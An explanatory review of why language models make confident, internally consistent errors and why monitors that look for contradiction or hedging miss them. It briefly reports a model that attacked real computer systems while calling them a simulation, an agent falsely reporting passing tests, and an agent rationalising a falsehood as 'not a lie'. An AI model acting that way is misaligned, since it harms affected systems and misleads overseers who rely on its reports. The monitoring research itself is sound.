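# Coherent but mistaken reasoning in language models, and why consistency-based monitors miss it

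## What a coherent error is and what a monitor can see

A coherent error is a false conclusion that a language model supports with reasoning that looks sound, does not contradict itself and shows no doubt. Such errors can be missed by monitors, the automatic checks that read a model's outputs, reasoning or internal activity and flag suspected faults, because many monitors treat contradiction, hedging ("perhaps", "I am not sure") or backtracking (dropping one step and trying another) as signs of a mistake. Coherent errors occur in arithmetic, in code review and in agents, which are models that run commands and use tools over many steps. In 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that one of its models had attacked real computer systems while repeatedly describing them as a simulation in its written reasoning.

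### How a model arrives at an answer

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe this process in their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*.

Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is", and the model assigns 0.6 to "Canberra" and 0.3 to "Sydney". Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, will print "Canberra" on every run. Sampling, which draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, will print "Sydney" about three times in ten. Repeated sampling therefore shows how widely the model's answers to a question are spread. If the model assigned 0.98 to "Sydney", nearly every sampled run would return the same mistake.

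Many current models write at length before they answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides such a run into the query, the reasoning trace (or chain of thought) and the answer. Developers train these models largely by rewarding a good final result, without grading the trace directly (Korbak, Balesni et al., *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). On hard tasks the trace serves as working memory. The model takes each token of the trace as input for the tokens that follow, so a false line near the start is part of the input for everything after it.

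The trace is text that the model produced, and it can leave out much of what determined the answer, so it is sometimes poor evidence of how the model reached that answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 experiment on openly available reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had very little causal effect on the answers.

### What a monitor receives

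The simplest monitor sees only the final answer. Others also read the trace. Some receive the token probabilities, which show how strongly the model favoured each word over the alternatives. A monitor with access to the model itself can read its internal activity, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. It usually does this through a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property, such as truth or deception. Agents also leave a record of the commands they ran, the files they changed and what the tools returned. The tool results are especially important because they may be the only part of the record that the model did not write.

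A monitor may also see a processed version of a trace instead of the raw one. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) order the material by its distance from the computation: internal activity, raw trace, processed trace (such as a provider's summary) and the explanation that a user sees. They warn that a summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look tidier than it was. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, because their experiments used only internal activity and raw traces. If they are right, an outside monitor could see an argument with no second thoughts even when the raw trace was full of them.

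Outsiders often cannot see a model's raw reasoning traces. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep them from the public. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports the same about OpenAI but describes an Anthropic setting that returns the raw trace to the caller, so the two accounts conflict on Anthropic.

### Four properties that come apart

Accuracy is a relation between an answer and the world. The capital of Australia is Canberra, whatever a model prints.

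Confidence is how strongly the model backs its answer. Researchers estimate it from the answer's wording, a percentage the model outputs, or the token probabilities, and these estimates can differ.

Coherence is a relation among the lines of a single trace. A trace is coherent here when no line contradicts another and every line that claims to follow from earlier ones does follow. (The literature is untidy on this. Lee and Hockenmaier reserve "coherence" for whether earlier steps supply what a later step needs, so that "add 42 to 16" is incoherent if the 42 came from nowhere, and they treat logical correctness separately as "validity".)

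*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines self-consistent errors by agreement across separate runs. A model makes such an error when its greedy answer to a question and fifteen further sampled answers all mean the same thing and are wrong.

Of these four, only accuracy depends on anything outside the model, and a false answer can score high on the other three. Those three don't always occur together either. A model could write eight tidy derivations that end in eight different numbers, or eight muddled ones that all end in the same number. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) separates confidence from agreement. Earlier studies had found that reasoning makes a model's errors more confident, and Althoubi found that it also makes wrong answers agree more often from run to run.

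Crossing coherence with accuracy gives four cases.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | What a coherence check reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent trace | Sound work, or a false line that happens to do no harm | Coherent error | No fault |
| Incoherent trace | Lucky or redundant reasoning | Visible muddle | Fault |

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) includes a trace in which a model reasons incoherently but reaches the right answer. The model was asked whether a list of facts supported the claim that a ship, the TS Leda, was not Norwegian. One fact was that some quiet, seaworthy ships have powerful steam turbines. The model concluded that the Leda had them, which does not follow, and based another step on that conclusion. Its answer was still correct because a different fact directly stated the ship's nationality.

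*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives an example of reasoning that is both incoherent and wrong, from a puzzle about the ages of three vehicles. The model noted that the sports car was older than the jeep and correctly worked out that it was also older than the wagon, but then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest. The researchers provoked this error by altering the model's internal activity during the run, so the example shows what such a failure looks like but not how common it is.

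A coherence check would flag both the ship and the vehicles examples, although one of the answers was right. It would pass every trace in the top row of the table, whether the answer was right or wrong, because it tests only whether the reasoning is coherent.

The number of solutions in each cell depends on the task, and coherence has proved hard to measure. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by three leading models to difficult physics questions. They classified 130 as right with no error in the reasoning, 24 as right with at least one false step, and 83 as wrong. In a pilot, they had also asked annotators to judge coherence. The annotators gave the same rating in 92.2% of 103 judgements, so the question provided almost no information and the researchers dropped it. The same annotators agreed well on whether the final answer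 was correct.

A correct answer with an orderly trace may still rest on bad reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school math problems where a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those invalid traces were well formed, with correct arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

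### A false premise followed by valid steps

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real trace in which a model gave 29 as the remainder when 1024 is divided by 33. The remainder is 1, since 33 × 31 = 1023. The model then used the wrong value in later products. A shorter calculation, finding the remainder when 2²⁵ is divided by 33, shows the effect of the same error.

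1. 2¹⁰ is 1024, which leaves a remainder of 29.
2. 2²⁰ is 2¹⁰ squared. 29 × 29 = 841, and 841 = 25 × 33 + 16, so the remainder is 16.
3. 2²⁵ is 2²⁰ × 2⁵. 16 × 32 = 512, and 512 = 15 × 33 + 17, so the remainder is 17.
4. The answer is 17.

The correct answer is 32. Lines 2 to 4 add no mistakes. Their multiplications and divisions are right, and the answer matches the line above it. A reader who checks each line only against earlier lines will find no error, because line 1 has no earlier line to contradict. Recomputing 1024 ÷ 33 reveals the error in seconds, but that check uses arithmetic from outside the trace.

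The original trace's answer also agreed with its faulty working, so Yu and colleagues recorded no contradiction when they compared the two. They class the slip as an invalid inference, although every later line uses it as a premise. Replacing 17 with 32 at the end would leave the derivation wrong, so a repair has to start at line 1 and redo whatever depends on it. Asking the model to review its own work may not help if the review starts from the same 29.

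The false premise need not be a number. Yu and colleagues include in their survey a study of graph colouring, the task of colouring points so that no two linked points share a colour. Some errors in that study may begin with the model inventing links, after which it reasons correctly about the wrong graph.

### Scoring confidence and scoring monitors

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence in each, about 90 should be correct; if only 60 are, the model is overconfident. A perfectly calibrated model would still get about ten of those 100 answers wrong, with the same 90% confidence in them as in the correct ones.

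In a hypothetical example, a monitor checks 100 answers for coherence, 20 of which are wrong. It flags five wrong answers and four right ones. The 15 wrong answers it misses are the coherent errors. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the monitor flags, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. Some papers instead report specificity, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

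A monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate need to be read together. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluated a check that alters a school mathematics problem and tests whether the trace predicts the new result. The check caught 83.6% of wrong traces but also rejected 45.5% of correct ones. If 20 of 100 traces were wrong, it would catch about 17 of them and reject about 36 correct ones, so roughly two in three alarms would be false.

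Many monitors give a score instead of a verdict, so their recall depends on the threshold the operator sets. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right answer, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

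Now suppose the score measures disagreement among repeated answers, as semantic entropy does by measuring how much they differ in meaning. If the wrong answer that scored 0.4 is one the model repeats on every run, its score falls to 0, it loses all three of its comparisons, and AUROC drops to 3/6, the level of guessing.

### Three explanations of one false statement

Suppose an agent reports "All tests passed" about a program that failed its tests.

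The report may be an honest error, a false statement that follows from what the model believes. The agent may have misread the log, for example. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a working definition of a model's belief: the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pressures it to lie, provided its answers to related questions are consistent with that answer.

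The reasoning may be biased, meaning that the model, knowingly or not, reads evidence selectively in favour of a conclusion that permits the action it prefers. The agent found the failure in the log and attributed it to a glitch, which let it finish the task. *Trilemma* (2026) reports another example, from an experiment in which agents had to keep the reason for a choice confidential. One agent's reasoning began by acknowledging that a statement was false and ended by concluding that it was "not a lie".

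Or it may be strategic fabrication, a false account that the model represents as false and gives for its effect. In that case, the agent registered the failure but reported a pass to win approval. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that knowing a statement is false is necessary for strategic fabrication but not sufficient, since models also produce falsehoods without aiming to mislead anyone.

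All three can produce the same sentence after the same trace. Yu and colleagues argue that a false answer does not establish intent, even if the model persists in it or contradicts itself. Under the scoring guide in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), contradiction does not establish intent either, because a mismatch between reasoning and answer can come from a typing slip or a mixed-up option label. For a strategic explanation, Yu and colleagues ask for evidence of what happens when researchers change the model's incentives and what information the model had when it wrote the statement.

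## How often models repeat the same wrong answer, and why

Larger language models make fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Tan and colleagues counted errors on short factual questions in nine open models and found that the larger models made fewer mistakes that vary from run to run, but mistakes repeated every time were about as common as in smaller models. Other studies show that this pattern depends on the task, and that a repeated error does not always mean the model lacks the right answer.

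### Counting the errors that repeat

Tan and colleagues identify self-consistent errors by comparing each wrong greedy answer with fifteen answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. A temperature of 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged, lower values favour more likely tokens, and 0 is equivalent to greedy decoding. Two answers count as the same if each entails the other, as "Sydney" and "It is Sydney" do. An error counts as self-consistent only if all fifteen samples match the greedy answer.

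This test is stricter at higher temperatures. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-word answer a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2. At temperature 1, the chance that fifteen samples are all wrong is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, giving roughly 0.94 and 0.06. The chance of fifteen matching wrong answers is then about 40%. The label therefore includes errors where the model gives the wrong answer a high probability but could still produce another answer, and a higher temperature or more samples would lower the count.

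The nine models were five from the Qwen2.5 family, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four from the Llama 3 family, with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from two datasets, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). As model size increased, inconsistent errors fell markedly, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Another model graded the answers, and a manual check of 300 found one disagreement, so the grading looks sound.

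Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 50 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 100 and 50. The self-consistent share rises from 14% to 33%, although the number of self-consistent errors stays the same. This matters for monitoring because every type of detector that Tan and colleagues tried did worse on self-consistent errors.

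If the number of repeated errors stays the same as models get larger, the errors aren't necessarily on the same questions. A larger model may correct some of a smaller model's repeated errors but consistently give one wrong answer to other questions, where the smaller model's wrong answers varied.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

The simplest explanation for a repeated error is that the model never learned the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors that a lack of knowledge could not explain. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) extended the method to more prompts.

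*HACK* first tests which answers a model knows. The model sees three solved examples and then answers the same question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. It counts as knowing the answer if all six responses match the reference exactly. By this measure, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters knew about two thirds of the TriviaQA answers and about a third of those in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The models nearly always got a question right all six times or not at all.

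The researchers then asked the known questions again, with different text before them. Some of these lead-ins ask for accuracy, some adopt a persona, one describes two students who only need to pass a test, and others imitate ordinary requests to a chatbot. Between about 4% and 14% of the known questions now got a wrong answer. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

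Finally, they measure how certain the model was of each wrong answer, in three ways:

- the probability of the answer's first token
- the gap between that probability and the runner-up's
- semantic entropy.

For each measure, they set the cutoff between "certain" and "uncertain" where it gives the fewest wrong answers above it plus right answers below it. They fit the cutoff on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which sets a stricter standard for certainty than the natural mix would. Even so, 9% to 43% of the errors counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The earlier paper, which used only two lead-ins, reported a range of 10% to 40%.

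These are percentages of the errors on known questions, not of all answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to 1,000 questions, and a new lead-in makes it miss 10% of them. If it makes 30% of those 100 errors with high certainty, that is 30 errors. This is a small share of the 1,000 questions, but a monitor that flags only low confidence would miss all 30.

High-certainty errors recurred on the same questions under different lead-ins more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of errors as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. On Natural Questions, the high-certainty errors overlapped by 13% to 41%, depending on the model and the certainty measure. Randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size overlapped by only 4% to 14%.

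Six matching answers measure only consistency, so they may not show that a model "knows" the answer. Simhi and colleagues tested their split between known and unknown questions by steering, adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity to push it towards the pattern seen with correct answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only where the model already has the right answer stored. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The difference supports their classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

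An error can therefore be stable under one wording and disappear under another, so self-consistency is a property of a model together with a particular prompt. Resampling the Arctic fox prompt might produce the fox every time, and no one could tell from those samples that the model had answered a plainer prompt correctly.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Tan and colleagues put each error into one of two bins. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a sliding scale instead, based on a standard formula from statistics:

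Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by error. It is 0 when every run gives the same wrong answer and 1 when the errors are pure scatter. We call it "variance share" here because "coherence" in the previous section meant agreement among the lines of one trace.

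An answer to a question with four options, A to D, can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. If A is correct, the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of one run is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. For example, a model might answer A four times and B six times in ten runs.

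1. The average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0).
2. Bias² is (1 − 0.4)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.72.
3. Each A run lies 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 from the average, and each B run lies 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 from it. Variance is the mean over the ten runs, (4 × 0.72 + 6 × 0.32) / 10 = 0.48.
4. The total is 1.20, which matches six wrong runs out of ten at 2 points each.

The variance share is 0.48 / 1.20, or 0.4. The table compares this model with two others.

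| Ten answers (A is correct) | Wrong | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| A four times, B six times | 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.4 |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 60% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.6 |

The top row shows a self-consistent error. The other two models are wrong equally often, but a majority vote over many runs will nearly always pick A for the model that scatters its mistakes and B for the model that concentrates them on B.

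Averaging does not remove bias either. Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from up to 32 runs of OpenAI's o4-mini. Variance fell in proportion to the number of runs, but bias did not change.

(The worked example uses the Brier score, one of three versions of the formula in the paper. The main results use a version based on logarithms, and all three showed similar patterns.)

### Length, difficulty and scale

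Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family in summer 2025, running each question at least thirty times. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how the model would behave in situations relevant to safety.

Their firmest result is that, on every task, the variance share was higher for questions on which the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This could simply reflect difficulty, since hard questions take longer. To check, they split the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had a much higher variance share and about the same accuracy, which rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation. Another possible explanation is that, for some questions, a long argument can support more of the wrong options than a short one can.

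Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers agree more often seems to conflict with Hägele and colleagues' result. The two may be compatible, because Hägele's team compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning rather than with no reasoning. The team also found that raising the reasoning budget, which lets a model think for longer, slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4.

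The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. The researchers sorted general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them and compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. On the easy questions, variance's share of the error fell as the models grew, so the remaining errors were more alike from run to run. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Bias and variance both shrank on these questions, but bias shrank faster. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

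In a separate experiment, researchers trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the paper's central measure is a share of error and doesn't measure how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost wholly incoherent even though it rarely errs, while a broken model that gives the same output to every input would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM added that coherence held steady or increased with model size in most of the experiments, so the paper was selective in emphasizing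 that larger models became less coherent.

The point about shares is right. If bias² falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance from 0.2 to 0.1, the model has improved on both, but the variance share has risen from a third to a half. One of the paper's authors replied under the post that "coherence" had caused confusion and "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Sohl-Dickstein, another author, defended the substance, arguing that a model with tiny bias and somewhat larger variance would be a much better position to be in. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and its variance share as inconsistent, which fits their data better than the original emphasis did.

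With that correction, Hägele and colleagues largely agree with Tan and colleagues on easy material. SciQ and TriviaQA test recall of short facts, and Hägele and colleagues also found that scale removes scattered errors faster than repeated ones on easier general-knowledge questions. The two studies differ on hard problems and long reasoning, where the remaining errors become less alike. Tan and colleagues' warning that repeated errors resist scaling is therefore well supported for factual recall, but extending it to long agent tasks would require new measurements. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, so neither shows how the trend continues in current ones.

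The two methods also differ in which errors they count as consistent. Tan and colleagues resampled an identical prompt. On multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues also varied the examples shown before the question, using ten sets with three runs each. An error that is stable under one set of examples but changes under another would count as self-consistent in the first study and add to the variance in the second. The Arctic fox error is an example.

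An agent can fail in three runs by reasoning correctly from a different false premise each time, so a high variance share doesn't mean that any single run was incoherent. An operator could detect the disagreement by comparing the runs, but only if they had the resources for several runs and the actions were reversible.

### Self-agreement and medical mistakes

Many systems use the same model to produce work and then review it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measures how well a model's answers agree across these two roles. It covers ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 491 concepts. In one of its twelve tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then has to solve its own question. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect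 agreement.

They then turned to a collection of realistic medical cases in which models had made mistakes that physicians confirmed. For each model and medical concept, they calculated how often the model repeated the known mistakes, and related that rate to two other numbers:

logit(mistake rate) = β₀ + β₁ × (exam accuracy) + β₂ × (self-agreement)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The regression includes exam accuracy, which averaged 90%, to separate self-agreement from medical knowledge. The estimated coefficient on self-agreement, β₂, was 1.116, so a model whose self-agreement is 0.1 higher has about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (e^0.1116 ≈ 1.12).

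This evidence is limited because the pattern appears between models, and there were only ten. After allowing for that, the p-value was 0.036, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Within a single model the link disappeared (β₂ fell to 0.147, with a p-value of 0.66), so high self-agreement on a topic does not predict mistakes on that topic. The result could help someone choose between models, but not flag individual answers.

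The association also weakened substantially without the test that checks whether a model will write an answer supported by incomplete reasoning and then endorse it. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate consistency from a general tendency to say yes. A model that approves too easily would often agree with itself, and might also approve advice that lacks a safety warning. That tendency alone could produce the correlation, even if consistency caused no mistakes.

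Mancoridis and Hitzig also reran 200 of their tests five times each, and on average 92% of the runs gave the most common verdict. The reruns check how stable their measure is and don't count repeated wrong answers, so the figures can't be combined with Tan and colleagues' counts. The study does show that a model's approval of its own work is weak evidence that the work is correct.

### Why a wrong answer becomes stable

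An explanation of stable errors has to account for both why the model is wrong and why it is wrong in the same way each time. The research explains the first much better than the second. The best direct evidence about stability concerns instruction tuning, and the other causes below are conjectured or deduced from how training works.

**Misconceptions in the training data (conjecture).** Pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, fits the model to the distribution of text in a large collection. If 95% of the texts that address a question repeat the same false belief, a model that fits them perfectly will give the false answer about 95% of the time. If the other 5% all give the same alternative answer, the chance that fifteen samples at temperature 0.5 all repeat the false answer is about 96%. Popular misconceptions should therefore produce very stable errors.

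Tan and colleagues suggest this cause, along with biases from later supervised training, but they did not test either. One of their figures counts against it as the main explanation. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had repeated one. If both models had absorbed the same popular falsehoods, the overlap would probably be higher. The comparison isn't decisive, because the Llama model is five times larger and may have learned more of the answers. Misconceptions also don't explain the errors in *HACK* well, because the models had already answered those questions correctly.

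Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains none. They show that any text generator can be used as a classifier that sorts valid statements from invalid ones, and that the generator's error rate is at least twice the classifier's, apart from some small terms. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the classifier can do little better than guess on facts it hasn't seen. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

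Wrong answers that come from missing knowledge tend to vary when the question is repeated. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

**Grading that rewards guessing (incentive proved, effect on stability deduced).** Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so even a very poor guess beats admitting ignorance, which scores 0. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess would average 2p − 1 and would beat admitting ignorance only when p was above one half. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise models for these tests teach them to state guesses as facts. This explains well why models don't hedge, but the paper's birthday example shows that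 a confident guess can still change from run to run.

A scoring rule that rewards only correct answers also favours settling on one guess. Suppose a model gives three candidate answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and that these match their real chances of being right. If it samples in proportion to those probabilities, it will be right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 34% of the time. If it always gives the top candidate, it will be right 40% of the time. Training under this rule therefore favours the fixed guess, which is a repeated error whenever the top candidate is wrong. How closely trained models follow this incentive has to be tested.

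**Instruction tuning can narrow the range of a model's outputs.** Simhi and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, which usually follows pretraining. About 20% of the original Mistral model's errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. The tuned model was therefore much more certain when it was wrong, and greater certainty in one answer means less variety when the model is sampled. The mechanism behind this increase in certainty is unknown.

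The increase does not appear in every measure. The share of Mistral's TriviaQA errors that counted as certain rose from 11% to 23% with tuning when certainty was measured by semantic entropy. The share on Natural Questions fell from 40% to 29% when certainty was measured by first-token probability. This may be partly because the threshold for "certain" was fitted separately in each case, so it can rise when a model becomes more confident about everything. Comparing finished models also cannot isolate which part of the tuning is responsible.

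**Training on the model's own majority answer (deduction).** A developer without an answer key can sample many answers to a question, treat the most common one as correct, and reward the runs that gave it. In the table above, the model that scatters its mistakes gives the correct answer, A, most often, so this training should move it towards being right every time. The model that gives the wrong answer, B, in six runs out of ten would be rewarded for B. Each round of training should then make B more common and more likely to remain the majority answer in the next round.

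If the process runs to the end, that model answers B every time. Its variance falls from 0.48 to 0, its bias² rises from 0.72 to 2, and its accuracy on the question drops from 40% to 0%. The overall harm depends on how many questions start with a wrong majority. On those questions, agreement between runs rises as accuracy falls, so a monitor that treats agreement as a sign of truth would rate the model higher after training than before.

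## Early commitment and anchoring, in models and in people

The causes in the previous section act mostly during training. A wrong answer can also become fixed within a single run, when an early line of the trace becomes input for all the later ones. People show a similar effect called anchoring, in which the first number or label they see pulls their later judgement towards it. Researchers have tested parts of this similarity, but the rest is still only an analogy.

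### How a guess becomes a premise

A model's probability for a whole text is a product with one factor for each token:

P(y₁, …, y_T | question) = P(y₁ | question) × P(y₂ | question, y₁) × … × P(y_T | question, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Every factor in the formula takes the earlier tokens as given, and an earlier token gets no less weight even if it was an unlikely draw. For example, the model from the first section gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3 as the capital of Australia.

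1. Sampling happens to pick "Sydney". A guess is now a word in the text, and the text doesn't show that it was a guess.
2. The model goes on to name the state. After "Sydney", the words "New South Wales" are nearly certain, and they are true of Sydney.
3. The model works out how far the capital is from Melbourne and gives roughly 700 km, the distance from Sydney. From Canberra it is about 470 km.

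The model was uncertain at only one token, and the text after it is confident. The model can still recover, but only if a continuation that contradicts the text becomes more probable than one that follows from it.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured this pattern in long factual answers by Qwen3 models. At the first unsupported claim, the model's uncertainty about its next token jumps, then halves within one token, while its disagreement with a stronger reference model takes three to five tokens to halve. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run, so a monitor based on it would be less likely to flag the follow-on errors.

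One unsupported claim also made the next more likely. Chakrabarti divided the rate of unsupported claims after an unsupported claim by the rate after a supported one. This ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 1.71 in one with 8 billion. The paper's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable goes too far, because the larger model made fewer unsupported claims in both situations. The rate after a supported claim fell from 0.74 to 0.29, and the ratios imply that the rate after an unsupported claim fell from about 0.80 to 0.50. However, an unsupported claim raised the rate by about 21 percentage points in the larger model, compared with 6 in the smallest.

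A hard topic could produce runs of errors without any one of them causing the next. Chakrabarti found the same effect within answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which makes topic difficulty a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since one part of an answer can be harder than another. A further experiment used the reference model's probabilities to adjust the choice of tokens only between a false claim and the claim after it. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors, though some of that benefit may come from the stronger model's knowledge rather than from stopping one error from causing the next.

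### Models that continue their own mistakes

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave the effect its common name in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim. When tested on these claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

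In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect under tighter control. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

If a model got each step right with a fixed probability p and never corrected itself, it would have a pᵗ chance of completing t steps without a mistake. That chance would drop to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, or about 69 steps when p is 0.99. The models did worse than a fixed p would imply, because their accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. Even the best model in this first test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

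To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, the drop in accuracy came from length alone, and accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The models were therefore making new mistakes, whereas in the remainder calculation in the first section, one false line passed through valid steps.

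Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, handled long histories well but still got worse when those histories contained errors. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the pattern in the text. The history also omits the thinking from earlier turns, which may help because the model works on each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns helped the non-thinking models too, but prompting them to check their answers only partly solved the problem.

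That remedy works between turns, but within one long trace the model's own earlier lines stay in its input. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) took runs that had ended in wrong answers, kept the first 15% of each and had models continue from there. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, fell by up to 27.5%, while openings from correct runs improved results by up to 20.2%. Adding "wait" or "however" after a bad opening to prompt the models to reconsider did not help them recover.

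Text from outside the model's own chain of reasoning seems to help more. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), bad openings lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score on AIME problems by 19.88 points, but by only 7.81 when it could also read the reasoning of parallel runs. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) found that accuracy fell as a misleading opening got longer, and that training models to continue from failed openings made them more robust. The trained models also gained slightly less from good openings.

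*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) classified 484 wrong answers that four open models gave to mathematics problems, and attributed 89% of them to an early deviation from which the model never recovered. The share was 93% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 80% for GPT-OSS-120B, so it may be lower still in stronger models. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) call this kind of lock-in committed failure.

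*The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (2025) seems to contradict this. It found that different solutions to the same question start in much the same way, often by restating the problem, and that most errors come later. The disagreement may come from different definitions of "early". The first 15% of a 10,000-token trace is 1,500 tokens, which is long enough for the model to choose a wrong method, while the opening line of a short solution rarely commits it to anything.

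### How early the answer is fixed

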